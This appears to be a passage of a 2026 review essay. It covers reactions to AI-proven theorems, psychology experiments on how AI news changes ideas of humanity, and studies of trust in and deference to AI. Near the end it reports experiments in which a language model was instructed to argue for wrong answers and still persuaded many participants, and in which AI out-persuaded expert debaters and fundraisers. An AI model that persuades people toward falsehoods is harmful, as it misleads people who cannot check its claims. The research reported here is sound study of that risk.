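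Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because of what had happened in mathematics.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Response | Overtaken by early December? |
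|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April | Bessis | Redefinition | No, though the proof he imagined came early |
| 11 August | Litt | Acceptance, as a premise | No |
| 12 August | Gowers | Acceptance, with a further test | In part, by the October release and the Riemann proof |
| 28 August | Schneier and Rafi | Redefinition | Yes on ability; undecided on new theory |
| 9 October | Frank | Dismissal, then replacement | No |
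| 29 October | Kasirzadeh | Redefinition | No |
| 13 November | Patel | Acceptance | No, but his earlier forecast was |
| 30 November | Pagel | Acceptance | No |

The judgments that became outdated, within weeks or months, were about what machines could not yet do. Those that survived were mostly about the purpose of mathematics, and their survival doesn't show that they are right, because proving a theorem cannot refute a view of that kind.

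Schneier and Rafi's demand for new theory was a fair redefinition. Theory-building is a large part of mathematics, a machine could do it, and they expected one to. Until someone can read the Riemann proof, it is hard to judge whether it contains such a theory. According to Torres, number theorists quoted in the press were already discussing what its new ideas might make possible.

Frank's argument is weaker than it looks. Formal rules let a machine check a proof, but they don't make one easy to find. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can settle every mathematical question, and there are too many possible proofs to try them all. Pagel says that nobody can solve these problems by brute force, and describes systems that propose a strategy, divide the problem into smaller claims and abandon dead ends. Much of mathematics had also already fallen to machines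 when Frank said that it was always going to. Gowers could have made that claim more credibly, since in 2000 he had imagined mathematicians ending up as users of theorem-proving machines, in a passage that *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes. Experiments will test Frank's separate claim about the physical sciences.

Kasirzadeh's view of mathematics as unfinished has a respectable precedent in Imre Lakatos, who in 1963 imagined a classroom revising its mathematical concepts. But if progress depends by definition on human purposes, a machine can contribute to it only on human terms. Her essay also reports a purer case of replacing one mark of human distinctiveness with another, in which a Fields medallist ended a talk on AI by calling for "new theories of care and love".

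Other writers have moved the line to asking questions, but *Calabi-Yau at 50* sees no reason why AI shouldn't create new problems, conjectures and fields as well as solve old problems. Jacob Tsimerman had already predicted in July, when he received his Fields Medal, that machines would cross this line too. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he expected AI to propose new conjectures and insightful definitions within a few years.

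### Early-career mathematicians

The best-known reactions came from people with secure jobs. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed researchers without that security. Their online questionnaire ran from 17 September to 8 October and received 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85 percent of respondents were graduate students and the rest were postdoctoral researchers.

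When asked whether the probability of their staying in academic mathematics had risen or fallen over the last couple of months, 69.9 percent of respondents said it had fallen. DeepTech reported this in a headline as seven in ten graduate students thinking of quitting, but the answers can't show that. Someone whose chance of staying fell from 95 percent to 90 would have given the same answer as someone about to leave.

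The sample is also not representative. The survey spread through departmental email lists, word of mouth and conference chats, so worried people may have been more likely to see and answer it. It grew out of a survey of MIT mathematics graduate students that the three had released earlier that September. The two surveys were too close together to show how opinion had changed over the year. The question about staying did not mention AI, although the form as a whole was about AI. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check and warn that their own opinions may have affected it. Almost everyone answered before OpenAI's October release, and everyone answered before the Riemann proof, so the answers may understate how alarmed people later became.

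The written comments are more revealing than the percentage. One respondent thought mathematics used to involve both solving and explaining, and that people would be left with explaining. Another feared that AI had devalued papers that had taken countless hours. Few of the commenters denied that machines can do mathematics, and many respondents seem upset because they accept it. Of those with an AI subscription, 62 percent paid for it themselves.

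### Who gets the credit

Some people accept that a result is correct and that finding it took real ability, but credit that ability to a person rather than the machine. This differs from dismissing the achievement, because everyone may agree that the reasoning was brilliant and disagree only about who did it.

Alpöge divides the credit for the Riemann proof between himself and Claude. In a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, he wrote that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge worked for Anthropic and so had a reason to praise its product, but he also gave up some of the glory for solving the most famous problem in mathematics. Torres summarises a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The case for crediting a person is much weaker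 for the OpenAI results.

Gowers had considered the question in May, in a passage quoted on Hacker News. He wrote that if a mathematician usefully guided a model, but the model had the main ideas and did all the technical work, we would probably not regard the solution as a major achievement of the mathematician. Weinreich (2026), in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, compares such a person to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. The novice is sure of one win or two draws, but has not played well. Weinreich opposes any use of AI in mathematics, but his comparison puts the machine in the role of a grandmaster.

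In September Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them. As of early October nobody knew what the enzymes do.

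If Mestre is right about the guidance, the discovery is weaker evidence of what the agents can do alone. Records of the prompts could help settle the question, as could a repeat of the search by people who know nothing of the Copenhagen work. The mathematician Ronnie Cheng had already run a similar test. After finishing a paper in combinatorics, but before making it public, Cheng gave the problem to an AI system named Danus. Weinreich reports that Danus produced an equivalent proof without access to Cheng's. Litt says that rival laboratories' models separately reached the same result several times in the summer of 2026. Such cases also make it harder to credit one person's guidance.

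Other disputes concern the conduct of companies. Guillen (2026) reports in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that just before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a related result, obtained with Alpöge, and accused OpenAI of misconduct. The theorem holds whether or not the accusation is true.

Some mathematicians would rather change how credit works. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Pavel Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) urge the profession to give up its "ownership culture" of priority and publication lists and to judge people more by talks, discussion and mentoring. Weinreich suggests that anyone who can show that they understand a paper as well as its author should be able to claim co-ownership, even years later. Until credit changes, mathematicians have a reason to keep their ideas to themselves. Several of Litt's colleagues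 have told him they will no longer discuss unfinished work, because a model may now need only a few key ideas to complete it.

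## Experiments on how AI news changes people's idea of the human

When a machine wins at Go or proves a famous theorem, the published reactions come mostly from players, mathematicians and philosophers. To find out how such news affects other people, psychologists have shown volunteers articles, pictures or videos about machines and then asked them what being human involves. Most of these experiments assign the material at random, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from what they saw.

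Most of the researchers start from social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner proposed in 1979 to explain conflict between human groups. People take part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to compare well with others. If another group outdoes theirs, they can try to leave their group, try to beat the other one, or change the terms of the comparison. Tajfel and Turner called this last response social creativity. In one of their examples, the French psychologist Gérard Lemaine had children compete at building huts and gave one team poorer materials. That team built a worse hut, laid out a small garden around it, and argued that the garden should count.

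The children added a new dimension of comparison, but they could also have played down the old one by saying that a solid hut is nothing to be proud of. People who hear that computers reason well can likewise put more weight on something else, such as love, or less weight on reasoning. A group may also dislike becoming hard to tell apart from another, even if nobody has outdone it. Psychologists call this distinctiveness threat.

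Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016), in *Blurring human–machine distinctions*, applied the idea to robots. Participants looked at pictures of mechanical robots, two-legged humanoids and androids, which closely resemble people, and expected androids to do the most damage to humans and human identity. This expectation depended on how the robots looked, not on how much mind participants attributed to them. In a second study, participants also judged androids the greatest threat to the distinction between humans and robots, and this perceived threat statistically accounted for the damage they expected. The studies are evidence that people dislike a blurred boundary, but they don't show whether people redraw it.

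Cha and colleagues studied this question in 2020. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, cite this work as evidence that people treat traits machines lack, such as emotionality, as more fundamental to humanity. But according to Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, participants' ratings did not change on the dimension where machines threatened people.

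### The AI Effect

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin of Stanford University became interested in the subject when AlphaGo was beating the best Go players. They noticed that people discussing such milestones often became defensive and started talking about what AI could not yet do. They tested this reaction in five studies with 5,111 people (Santoro and Monin, 2023).

Santoro and Monin began with a list of 20 human attributes. They thought AI shared ten of them: computing, remembering, forecasting, following rules, using logic, using language, communicating, recognising faces, and sensing temperature and sound. They thought the other ten were distinctive to humans: beliefs, desires, happiness, love, humour, morality, spirituality, personality, relationships and culture. Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, reports that 200 people then rated how capable humans and AI were of each. The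 gap was small for the first ten and large for the second, as Santoro and Monin had expected. But participants rated humans as more capable on all 20, including computation, even though a pocket calculator computes better than any person.

In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctive attributes, such as personality, morality and relationships. Santoro and Monin named this the AI Effect.

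The third study tested whether anthropomorphism was responsible, since reading about any non-human thing in human terms might have had the same result. The fourth addressed the possibility of a demand effect, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Santoro and Monin concluded that demand did not fully explain the AI Effect. In the fifth study, they replaced the article with a brief mention that AI was advancing, and the ratings of distinctive attributes still rose.

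They had also predicted that people would downgrade the shared attributes, but those who read about AI rated logic, language and memory as no less essential to being human than those who read about trees did. The main experiment had about 400 people in each group, enough for roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall of a fifth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect by the standards of psychology.

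One possible reason is that participants did not feel outdone. If they thought, like the 200 people in the first study, that humans were still better than AI at logic, they had no need to belittle logic. Another is that a trait can be essential to humans without being unique to them, as breathing is. Someone can accept that machines use logic and still think that a being without any logic would hardly be human.

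There is some evidence that people can come to see a capacity as less unique to humans without thinking they have less of it themselves. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, asked people about their own minds before and after showing them ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions. According to pilyoung's online summary, the 133 participants rated their own capacities to act and to feel more highly afterwards, but thought both were less uniquely human. The sample is small, and people's answers can change when they are asked the same questions twice. Still, if people accepted that machines share these capacities, we would expect this drop in perceived uniqueness, and a study that asked only which capacities are essential to being human would miss it.

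After Deep Blue, Douglas Hofstadter gave up chess as a sign of thought and put more weight on music and literature. The AI Effect is only the second half of this replacement, because Santoro and Monin's participants put more weight on love and humour but did not give up logic.

### Did robots make agency less essential?

Xu and colleagues, at Beijing Normal University, divided the mind into agency, the capacity to think, plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. They predicted that people who thought robots had a lot of agency would consider agency less important to being human.

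In the first experiment, 240 people in China were divided into three groups. One group read that robots such as ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot Ernie Bot had reached a remarkable level of agency. Another read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the robot dog Spot were still in their infancy. The third read nothing. All participants then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average rating was 4.65 among those who read about capable robots, 5.20 among those who read about limited ones and 5.01 among those who read nothing. The first two averages differ by 0.59 standard deviations.

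The second experiment, with 350 people, repeated the comparison and also measured distinctiveness threat by asking how much people agreed with statements such as that robots blur the boundary between humans and machines. People who had read about capable robots agreed more strongly with these statements (5.10 out of 7, against 4.09) and again rated agency lower, but the two groups' ratings of experience did not differ. Threat statistically accounted for part of the effect on agency, though the confidence interval for that part (−0.179 to −0.008) came close to zero.

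In the third experiment, the team tried to change the threat itself. All 330 participants read about advances in robots. Half then read that robots' behaviour was enough to establish agency like ours. The other half read that it was not, because robots' underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. The first group rated agency lower, but by only about 0.23 standard deviations (p = .034).

| | Santoro and Monin | Xu and colleagues |
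|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5,111 in five studies | 920 in three experiments, all Chinese |
| Timing | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
| Main comparison | An article on AI against one on trees | Capable robots against limited ones |
| Question | How essential is this to being human? | Is this more essential for humans or for robots? |
| Traits that machines seem to have | No change | Rated lower |
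| Traits that machines seem to lack | Rated higher | No change |

Sample size alone does not explain the disagreement, because Santoro and Monin's main experiment would almost certainly have detected a fall as large as the one Xu and colleagues found in their first experiment.

The wording of the question is a more plausible explanation. Xu and colleagues asked participants to weigh humans against robots on a single scale, so a rating can fall because people come to think an ability matters more to robots than they had thought. Someone who has just learned that ChatGPT can plan may move from 5 towards the midpoint of 4 while still thinking planning is as important to humans as before. Even the people who had read about capable robots stayed above the midpoint on average. The third experiment has the same problem, since people who have just read that robots lack agency like ours have a reason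 to call agency more essential for humans than for robots, whether or not they feel threatened. Asking people who had read the Chinese materials Santoro and Monin's question instead would show how much of the effect remains.

Xu and colleagues explain the disagreements differently. They suggest that the earlier studies used abilities people had long regarded as shared with machines, such as computation and detecting sounds, so the ratings started low and had little room to fall. This is plausible for detecting sounds but less so for language and logic, and both teams' lists include communication. Morality fits the explanation even less well. Santoro and Monin counted it as distinctive and found that AI news raised its rating, while Xu and colleagues counted it as part of agency, for which ratings fell on average.

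Xu and colleagues point out that both groups in their second experiment were thinking about robots. If any mention of AI advances makes people place more importance on feelings, which machines seem to lack, both groups may already have rated experience highly. Testing this would require a group that had heard nothing about robots. The first experiment had such a group, but the team asked it only about agency, and the question mentioned robots.

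Nationality does not seem to be the explanation either. *Unity without uniformity* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies run at Nankai University in Tianjin. The team first surveyed people on which mental features humans do and don't share with generative AI, then drew some participants' attention to generative AI. Those participants put more emphasis on the features that set humans apart, as Santoro and Monin's participants had. The tendency was stronger among people with more anthropocentric beliefs, and it persisted when participants could also choose to compete with AI. This conceptual replication, which tested the same idea with different materials, makes the AI Effect the better supported of the two findings.

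### Denying the trait to machines

People can also protect human distinctiveness by denying that machines have the trait. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, tested how far people would take this denial by asking about hypothetical robots that look and think exactly like people. In the first of six experiments, some of the 204 participants saw a photograph of a person and were told it showed a human, while others saw a photograph from the same set and were told it showed an advanced robot. The second group expected to feel less comfortable with the individual pictured, though more comfortable than people who saw one of today's slightly eerie humanoids.

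Later experiments linked this discomfort to qualities that are hard to observe, such as consciousness, empathy, a soul and the ability to experience meaning. Participants thought the perfect robots lacked these qualities, largely because the robots had no biological origin. When the researchers described the robots as capable of consciousness, participants became more comfortable but still worried about human distinctiveness.

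De Freitas and colleagues call this attitude speciesism and contrast it with a rational assessment of what the robots can do. But anyone who agrees with some philosophers that consciousness depends on biology has a reason to doubt that a robot could be conscious, however well it behaved. The sixth experiment is stronger evidence of motivated thinking. When the researchers presented the robots as workers in hazardous environments, people showed less moral concern for them and were less willing to grant that they could understand being harmed, even though a dangerous job is no evidence about what a worker can understand. Similarly, American meat-eaters had attributed slightly less mind to an animal when they learned that it was going to slaughter.

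The psychologist Ali Ladak and colleagues call one form of this bias "substratism", the moral devaluation of AI because it is made of silicon and wires instead of flesh and blood. Their abstract in the University of Kent's *Social Psychology of AI Preconference Full Programme* (2026) covers five preregistered studies with 2,129 people. Because substratism concerns what people owe a machine, someone could hold this attitude while accepting every finding about the machine's abilities.

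Other people deny that the machine has the ability. *Defending Human Identity*, a National University of Singapore poster by Jiaqian Wang (2026), presented ten studies on the zero-sum belief that whatever AI gains, humans lose. Wang concluded that this belief makes AI seem a greater threat to human identity, and that people then defend themselves by denying AI's competence and refusing to identify with it. The effect was stronger when AI was superior and when humans and AI shared the task, and weaker when the task was dangerous. This would help explain why some people dismiss a machine's success that others take calmly. The weaker effect for dangerous tasks also suggests that people mind less about losing work they never wanted. But the abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so readers cannot judge how large or reliable these effects are.

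### Treating people more like machines

People may fall back on feelings as what sets humans apart, but machines can seem to have feelings too. In five preregistered experiments with about 1,900 people, Kim and McGill found that participants thought slightly less of other people when machines seemed to have feelings.

Kim and McGill explain this by how people judge a category from an example. Thinking about a politician caught up in a scandal makes politicians in general seem less trustworthy, because the example becomes part of people's picture of the group. This is called assimilation. If the example is too extreme to belong, people compare against it instead and the effect reverses, so thinking about Michael Jordan makes people feel less athletic. Kim and McGill reasoned that a machine that appears to have emotions seems human enough to influence people's picture of humanity, but that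 it lowers their view of humanity because they still credit it with much less mind than a person.

In the first experiment, 195 people watched a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing or running an obstacle course. Those who saw it dance thought the robot had more of a mind. They were also more supportive of replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms and tracking their every movement. Their average support was 3.04 out of 7, compared with 2.64 in the other group, though the difference for tracking was not significant on its own.

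The second experiment tested whether the effect could be reversed. Some of the 451 participants also read that Atlas could see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. The dancing robot made people attribute less humanity to others when they hadn't read this, as the theory predicts, but more when they had. The result counts against the idea that people think less of humans because machines outperform them, since the robot with superhuman sight had the opposite effect.

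The third experiment compared emotional and cognitive abilities in machines. Its 651 participants read about a virtual therapist that responds to subtle emotions, a program that makes intricate medical diagnoses, or a simple survey tool. On a seven-point scale of how far they dehumanised other people, the three groups averaged 3.12, 2.92 and 2.86 respectively. Only the therapist group differed significantly from the survey tool group, so reading about a machine's cognitive ability apparently did not make people dehumanise others more.

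Kim and McGill then tested real choices. In one experiment, 280 people read an article that described AI as either emotionally capable or emotionally limited, and also read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses. They then chose which gift card they wanted to receive if they won a draw. Of those who had read about emotionally capable AI, 65 percent chose Amazon's card, compared with 52 percent of the others. In the last experiment, 331 people could donate a 25-cent bonus to a fund for the mental health of customer service staff. About 37 percent donated it after reading about a virtual assistant that adapts to customers' emotions, compared with 50 percent after reading about one that writes summaries.

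LSE, Kim's own university, summarized the research under the headline *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*. That is fair to the last two experiments but overstates the first, where both groups mostly disliked the harsh proposals. Several of the differences are also barely statistically significant (p = .036 for the gift cards), so other teams should repeat the work before employers rely on it.

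The results are also hard to reconcile with social identity theory. A machine that seems to feel threatens human distinctiveness more than one that only calculates, so we might expect people to defend humanity rather than think less of it. Kim and McGill measured feelings of threat in their second experiment, but these did not explain the result. However, they deliberately avoided androids, and they suggest that a machine that looks alarmingly like a person might have the opposite effect. Ferrari's participants found androids the most threatening, but they were not asked afterwards how human other people seemed.

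### LLMorphism

In *LLMorphism*, the psychologist Valerio Capraro (2026) worries that language models may have a similar effect, leading people to the biased belief that human thought works like a large language model. Fluent language used to be good evidence of a human mind. Now that machines produce it too, he argues, people may reason backwards from a model's humanlike language and conclude that humans might think like the model.

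He proposes two ways the belief could spread. One is analogy, in which people conclude that humans and LLMs work alike because they produce similar language. The other is vocabulary. Earlier generations described the mind in terms of hydraulics, machinery and computers, and people can now speak of their own "training data" or say that they "hallucinated" a memory. Unlike dehumanisation, LLMorphism need not involve contempt, and people can apply it to themselves.

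People who talk this way are easy to find. Boing Boing's *The case for thinking of yourself as a meat-based language model* (2026) describes an essay by Arturo Nereu, who has read more than 300 books in five years and remembers almost none of them in detail. What he read still influences his decisions, but he can't trace an idea to its source. He sees a parallel with language models, but he doesn't quite believe that people are language models, so he is not a clear case of what Capraro has in mind.

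Capraro admits that there is no direct evidence yet of how common LLMorphism is or what effects it has. He hypothesizes, for example, that employers may find workers easier to replace if they see them as producers of text, or that doctors may attend too much to what patients say and too little to how they look. Kim and McGill's third experiment gives some reason for doubt, since an intelligent program without emotional abilities did not lower people's view of others. But the program was a diagnostic tool, not a fluent conversationalist, so the experiment did not test Capraro's idea directly.

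Capraro is right that similar sentences can come from different processes, so a model's fluency does not show that people think as it does. But part of his supporting case is out of date. He cites a 2024 paper for the view that models are still limited in reasoning, and in the month his own paper appeared, a model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. To measure LLMorphism, a researcher would also have to specify which comparisons between people and models are mistaken. Capraro accepts that people predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned, so agreeing with that would not be a sign of bias.

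### Lasting change

In most of these experiments, people read or watched something for a few minutes and then answered questions. The changes were usually a fraction of a point on a seven-point scale. Changes that small might fade by the next day or build up over hundreds of headlines.

There is a little evidence that AI news affects what people do outside a questionnaire. In *Poets Over Quants* (2025), Gamez-Djokic, Waytz and Kouchaki studied how the threat of automation affects the value people place on creativity. Esade's *The invisible shift* reports that graduating science and engineering students who had read about AI taking jobs were more likely to highlight creative skills on their résumés, and that professional graphic designers responded similarly. But résumés are written for employers, so the students may have guessed which skills would still earn a salary without changing their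 idea of what makes them human.

Monin told Simmons in 2023 that constant news about AI was probably already causing the AI Effect on a much larger scale. He and Santoro were less sure in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). They had collected their data in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known, and they wondered whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened, or will get used to each advance and stop adjusting their idea of the human.

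Repeating the original experiment would not settle this. In 2022, people who read about trees could serve as a comparison group because AI was not much on people's minds, but people who read about trees today have had four years of news about AI. If both groups now gave the same answers, it could mean that people no longer react to AI news, or that both groups had already changed. Researchers could show which by asking comparable samples about the same 20 attributes every year, since ratings of love, humour and morality would rise if people were changing and stay level if they no longer reacted. They should also ask each time which of the 20 attributes people think machines have, because Santoro and Monin's division into shared and distinctive attributes is based on the opinions of 200 people from before ChatGPT, and many users have since met chatbots that tell jokes and seem to have personalities.

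## Trust in machines and deference to them after they match people

What people consider essential to being human would matter more if it predicted whom they believe. Someone who thinks machines share our logic but not our morality or love might accept a machine's advice about a tax return but ignore its advice about a marriage. *Trust* here means willingness to rely on a system, whether stated or shown in behavior. *Deference* means adopting the system's judgment in place of one's own.

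In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to forecast how well business students would do, and let them stake a bonus on either their own forecasts or those of a statistical model. People who had seen the model work, including its mistakes, were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it beat a human. Dietvorst named this algorithm aversion. *Human aversion?* (2025) summarises the finding by saying that people penalise algorithms for errors that they forgive in humans.

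Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported the opposite in 2019. Participants made estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answers. They moved further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from people. Logg called this algorithm appreciation. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) also notes that specialists in a field are often more averse to algorithms than other people are.

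Also in 2019, Noah Castelo and colleagues asked people how far they would trust a human or an algorithm with various tasks. People favoured the human by a wide margin for tasks that seemed subjective, such as recommending a romantic partner, and by a much narrower one for tasks that seemed objective, such as analysing data. In the AI Effect, news of AI advances makes people put more weight on traits such as love and morality. Together, these findings suggest that people will defer to machines about logic but resist them about feeling, morality and relationships, even when the machines do equally good work.

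### What the pooled studies show

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues, supports part of this prediction. It pooled 163 studies that compared preferences for AI and for humans. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated how capable AI seemed in each setting and how much personalisation the task needed. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable than humans and the task needed no personalisation, as in forecasting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting.

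Personalisation is different from feeling. A treatment plan has to fit the patient but need not involve emotion, and a painting in a gallery is not tailored to anyone. On Qin's account, people would object to a machine painter only if they thought it painted badly, whereas people who reserve art for humans would object however well it painted.

The average aversion to AI is small. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that people responded to AI 0.21 standard deviations less favourably than to humans (d = −0.21). At that size, a randomly chosen person judging a human would give a more favourable answer than a randomly chosen person judging an AI about 56 times in 100. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, also found a small reluctance and reported that it was shrinking.

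Preferences for advice follow the predicted order. In *Me vs. the machine?*, 283 people rated ten topics on a scale from 0 (prefer AI) to 100 (prefer a human). They leaned towards humans on average (63), and most strongly for dating and relationships. They leaned slightly towards AI for technology (46) and for no other topic. However, people who defer to machines about anything calculable should also have preferred AI for finance, which was one of the ten topics.

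### The same work under two labels

We cannot tell from such surveys whether people object to the machine or just expect worse advice from it. A better experiment gives everyone the same advice and varies only whether it is labeled as coming from a person or a machine.

In 2023, Kobe Millet and colleagues ran four experiments on art with 1,708 people. Participants found the same work less creative and less awe-inspiring when it was labeled as made by AI. Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) note in *Made in the Image of the Creator?* that the effect was strongest among people who thought creativity was uniquely human and part of the essence of being human. This is the most direct evidence that where people draw the line predicts how they judge a machine's work, although people with that belief may also differ from others in other ways.

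In *Will people embrace AI art?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues had 60 Chinese students rate 80 AI-generated paintings, half labelled "Created by AI" and half bearing an invented painter's name. The students rated the supposedly human paintings higher for creativity (d = 0.63), liking (0.73), delicacy (0.81) and aesthetic value (0.92). These effect sizes are probably too high, because they match a formula for comparing two separate groups, whereas the same students rated both sets here. The usual formula for ratings by the same people gives 0.44 to 0.65. When 62 other people rated the paintings without labels, their ratings did not differ significantly between the two sets.

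The same team then asked 102 students to rate scientific ideas for using new materials, such as preserving fresh flowers in a clear resin. Students who saw labels rated the "AI" ideas about as novel and useful as the others. This matches the prediction, but only about half of the students saw labels, and the statistical evidence for no effect was weak to moderate.

The results for art have a simpler explanation, however. Carson and colleagues cite research from 2015 in which people found handmade goods more attractive than machine-made ones, so the preference is older than today's image generators. Dolese (2026) argues in *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* that audiences value a work as the result of a human act, and struggle to connect an AI image to one. On this view, the AI label gives them relevant information, just as a museum gains relevant information when it learns that its Vermeer is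 a forgery. Effort seems to matter too. Zhang and colleagues made up a program called SuperPainter that supposedly took 30 to 40 minutes over each picture. Students rated the pictures attributed to it as more creative than those attributed to an ordinary AI, though they did not like them significantly more.

Zhang and colleagues also reported that threat increases the bias. They had 120 students choose between pairs of paintings after reading about a company considering buying an AI model. Students who read that the model might replace the company's artists chose fewer AI-labelled paintings than those who read that it would help the artists (d = 0.48 to 1.26, depending on the question). But the instructions presented the task as a trial of the model, so students in the first group may have been protecting the artists' jobs without feeling any threat to human distinctiveness.

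Some creativity researchers, meanwhile, want to change their own criterion. Psychologists usually define creativity as producing something original and effective. Carson and colleagues report that AI can now do both, and that some researchers want to add authenticity, which means that a work expresses its maker's own values and experience. Anatoliy Kharkhurin had proposed authenticity as a criterion by 2014, so this redefinition is not simply a reaction to AI's success. There is also separate evidence for it. In three experiments with 651 people, Carson and colleagues found that creators felt less authentic about work they had made with AI, and less connected to it. But if authenticity requires a human life, no machine could meet the new criterion.

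People treat feelings as even more distinctively human. In 2025 Matan Rubin and colleagues asked 725 people to describe a recent emotional experience, then wait a minute for a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but some people were led to think another participant had written theirs. They found the reply more empathic than people who thought it came from an AI (d = 0.34). Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the experiment with 272 people and a different model, and found a slightly larger effect (d = 0.47). The gap was smaller, and not significant, for understanding an emotion than for sharing it or caring about the person. Both groups still rated the replies above 8 out of 10 for empathy on average.

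People can also welcome a machine's help, and even prefer to confide in it, because they believe it doesn't feel. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, ran six studies with 3,341 people on support after minor upsets, such as a rude remark. People worried less about being judged when the support came from an AI, and this improved their well-being. They also expected so little empathy from an AI that it more easily exceeded their expectations, which made its support seem more effective. The human supporters were strangers or co-workers, not close friends, and nobody measured how long the benefits lasted.

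Morality is the remaining part of the prediction. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a newspaper column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and had GPT-4 answer them in a similar style. They divided 642 people into three groups:

| What people saw | Share preferring the human |
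|---|---|
| Only the dilemmas | 72.6% |
| Both answers, with their true sources | 53.2% |
| Both answers, without sources | 46.3% |

Support for the AI fell by about seven percentage points when the sources were named, and by a further nineteen when people could not read its advice. Part of the larger drop may reflect a different question, since people who could not read the advice chose an adviser, while the others judged which answer was more useful. But most of the resistance seems to have been to the idea of a machine giving moral advice, and it weakened when people could read what the machine had written.

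### What people say and what they do

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 48 percent of American adults agreed that AI is a likely cause of human extinction. Yet by August 2026, according to Gallup, 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 percent at least a few times a week, and 16 percent every day. In February, those figures were 50, 28 and 13 percent, according to *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026).

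People can fear what AI will do to the world and still use it to summarise a meeting, and some employers may require them to. Using a system is also different from deferring to it, since a person can ask for a draft and rewrite every line. People's statements about trust may also partly reflect convention. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that every language model asked Castelo's question gave humans higher trust ratings than algorithms. The models learned from human writing, so their ratings may reflect a common opinion.

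*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured deference more directly. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. The questions were so hard that students in a pre-test got only 47 percent right. Participants then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. The model was consistently right for some participants and consistently wrong for others.

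When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable model persuaded them 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without this feedback, the model that was always wrong still persuaded them 48 percent of the time, and the one that was always right persuaded them no more often (38 percent). Reliance started high and fell only when people had evidence of mistakes, which fits both early findings. People could recognize the mistakes only when somebody told them the correct answer.

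In another of the experiments, participants followed language models 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent. This looks like the predicted deference to machines on logic, but the human advisers were other participants, who may have argued less well. The gap therefore doesn't show that people trusted the models more because they were machines.

The prediction is less accurate for politics and charity, where moral judgment matters more. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people's views on British policies by 8.3 points out of 100, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by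 about 7 pence, and AI by about 21. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the fundraisers.

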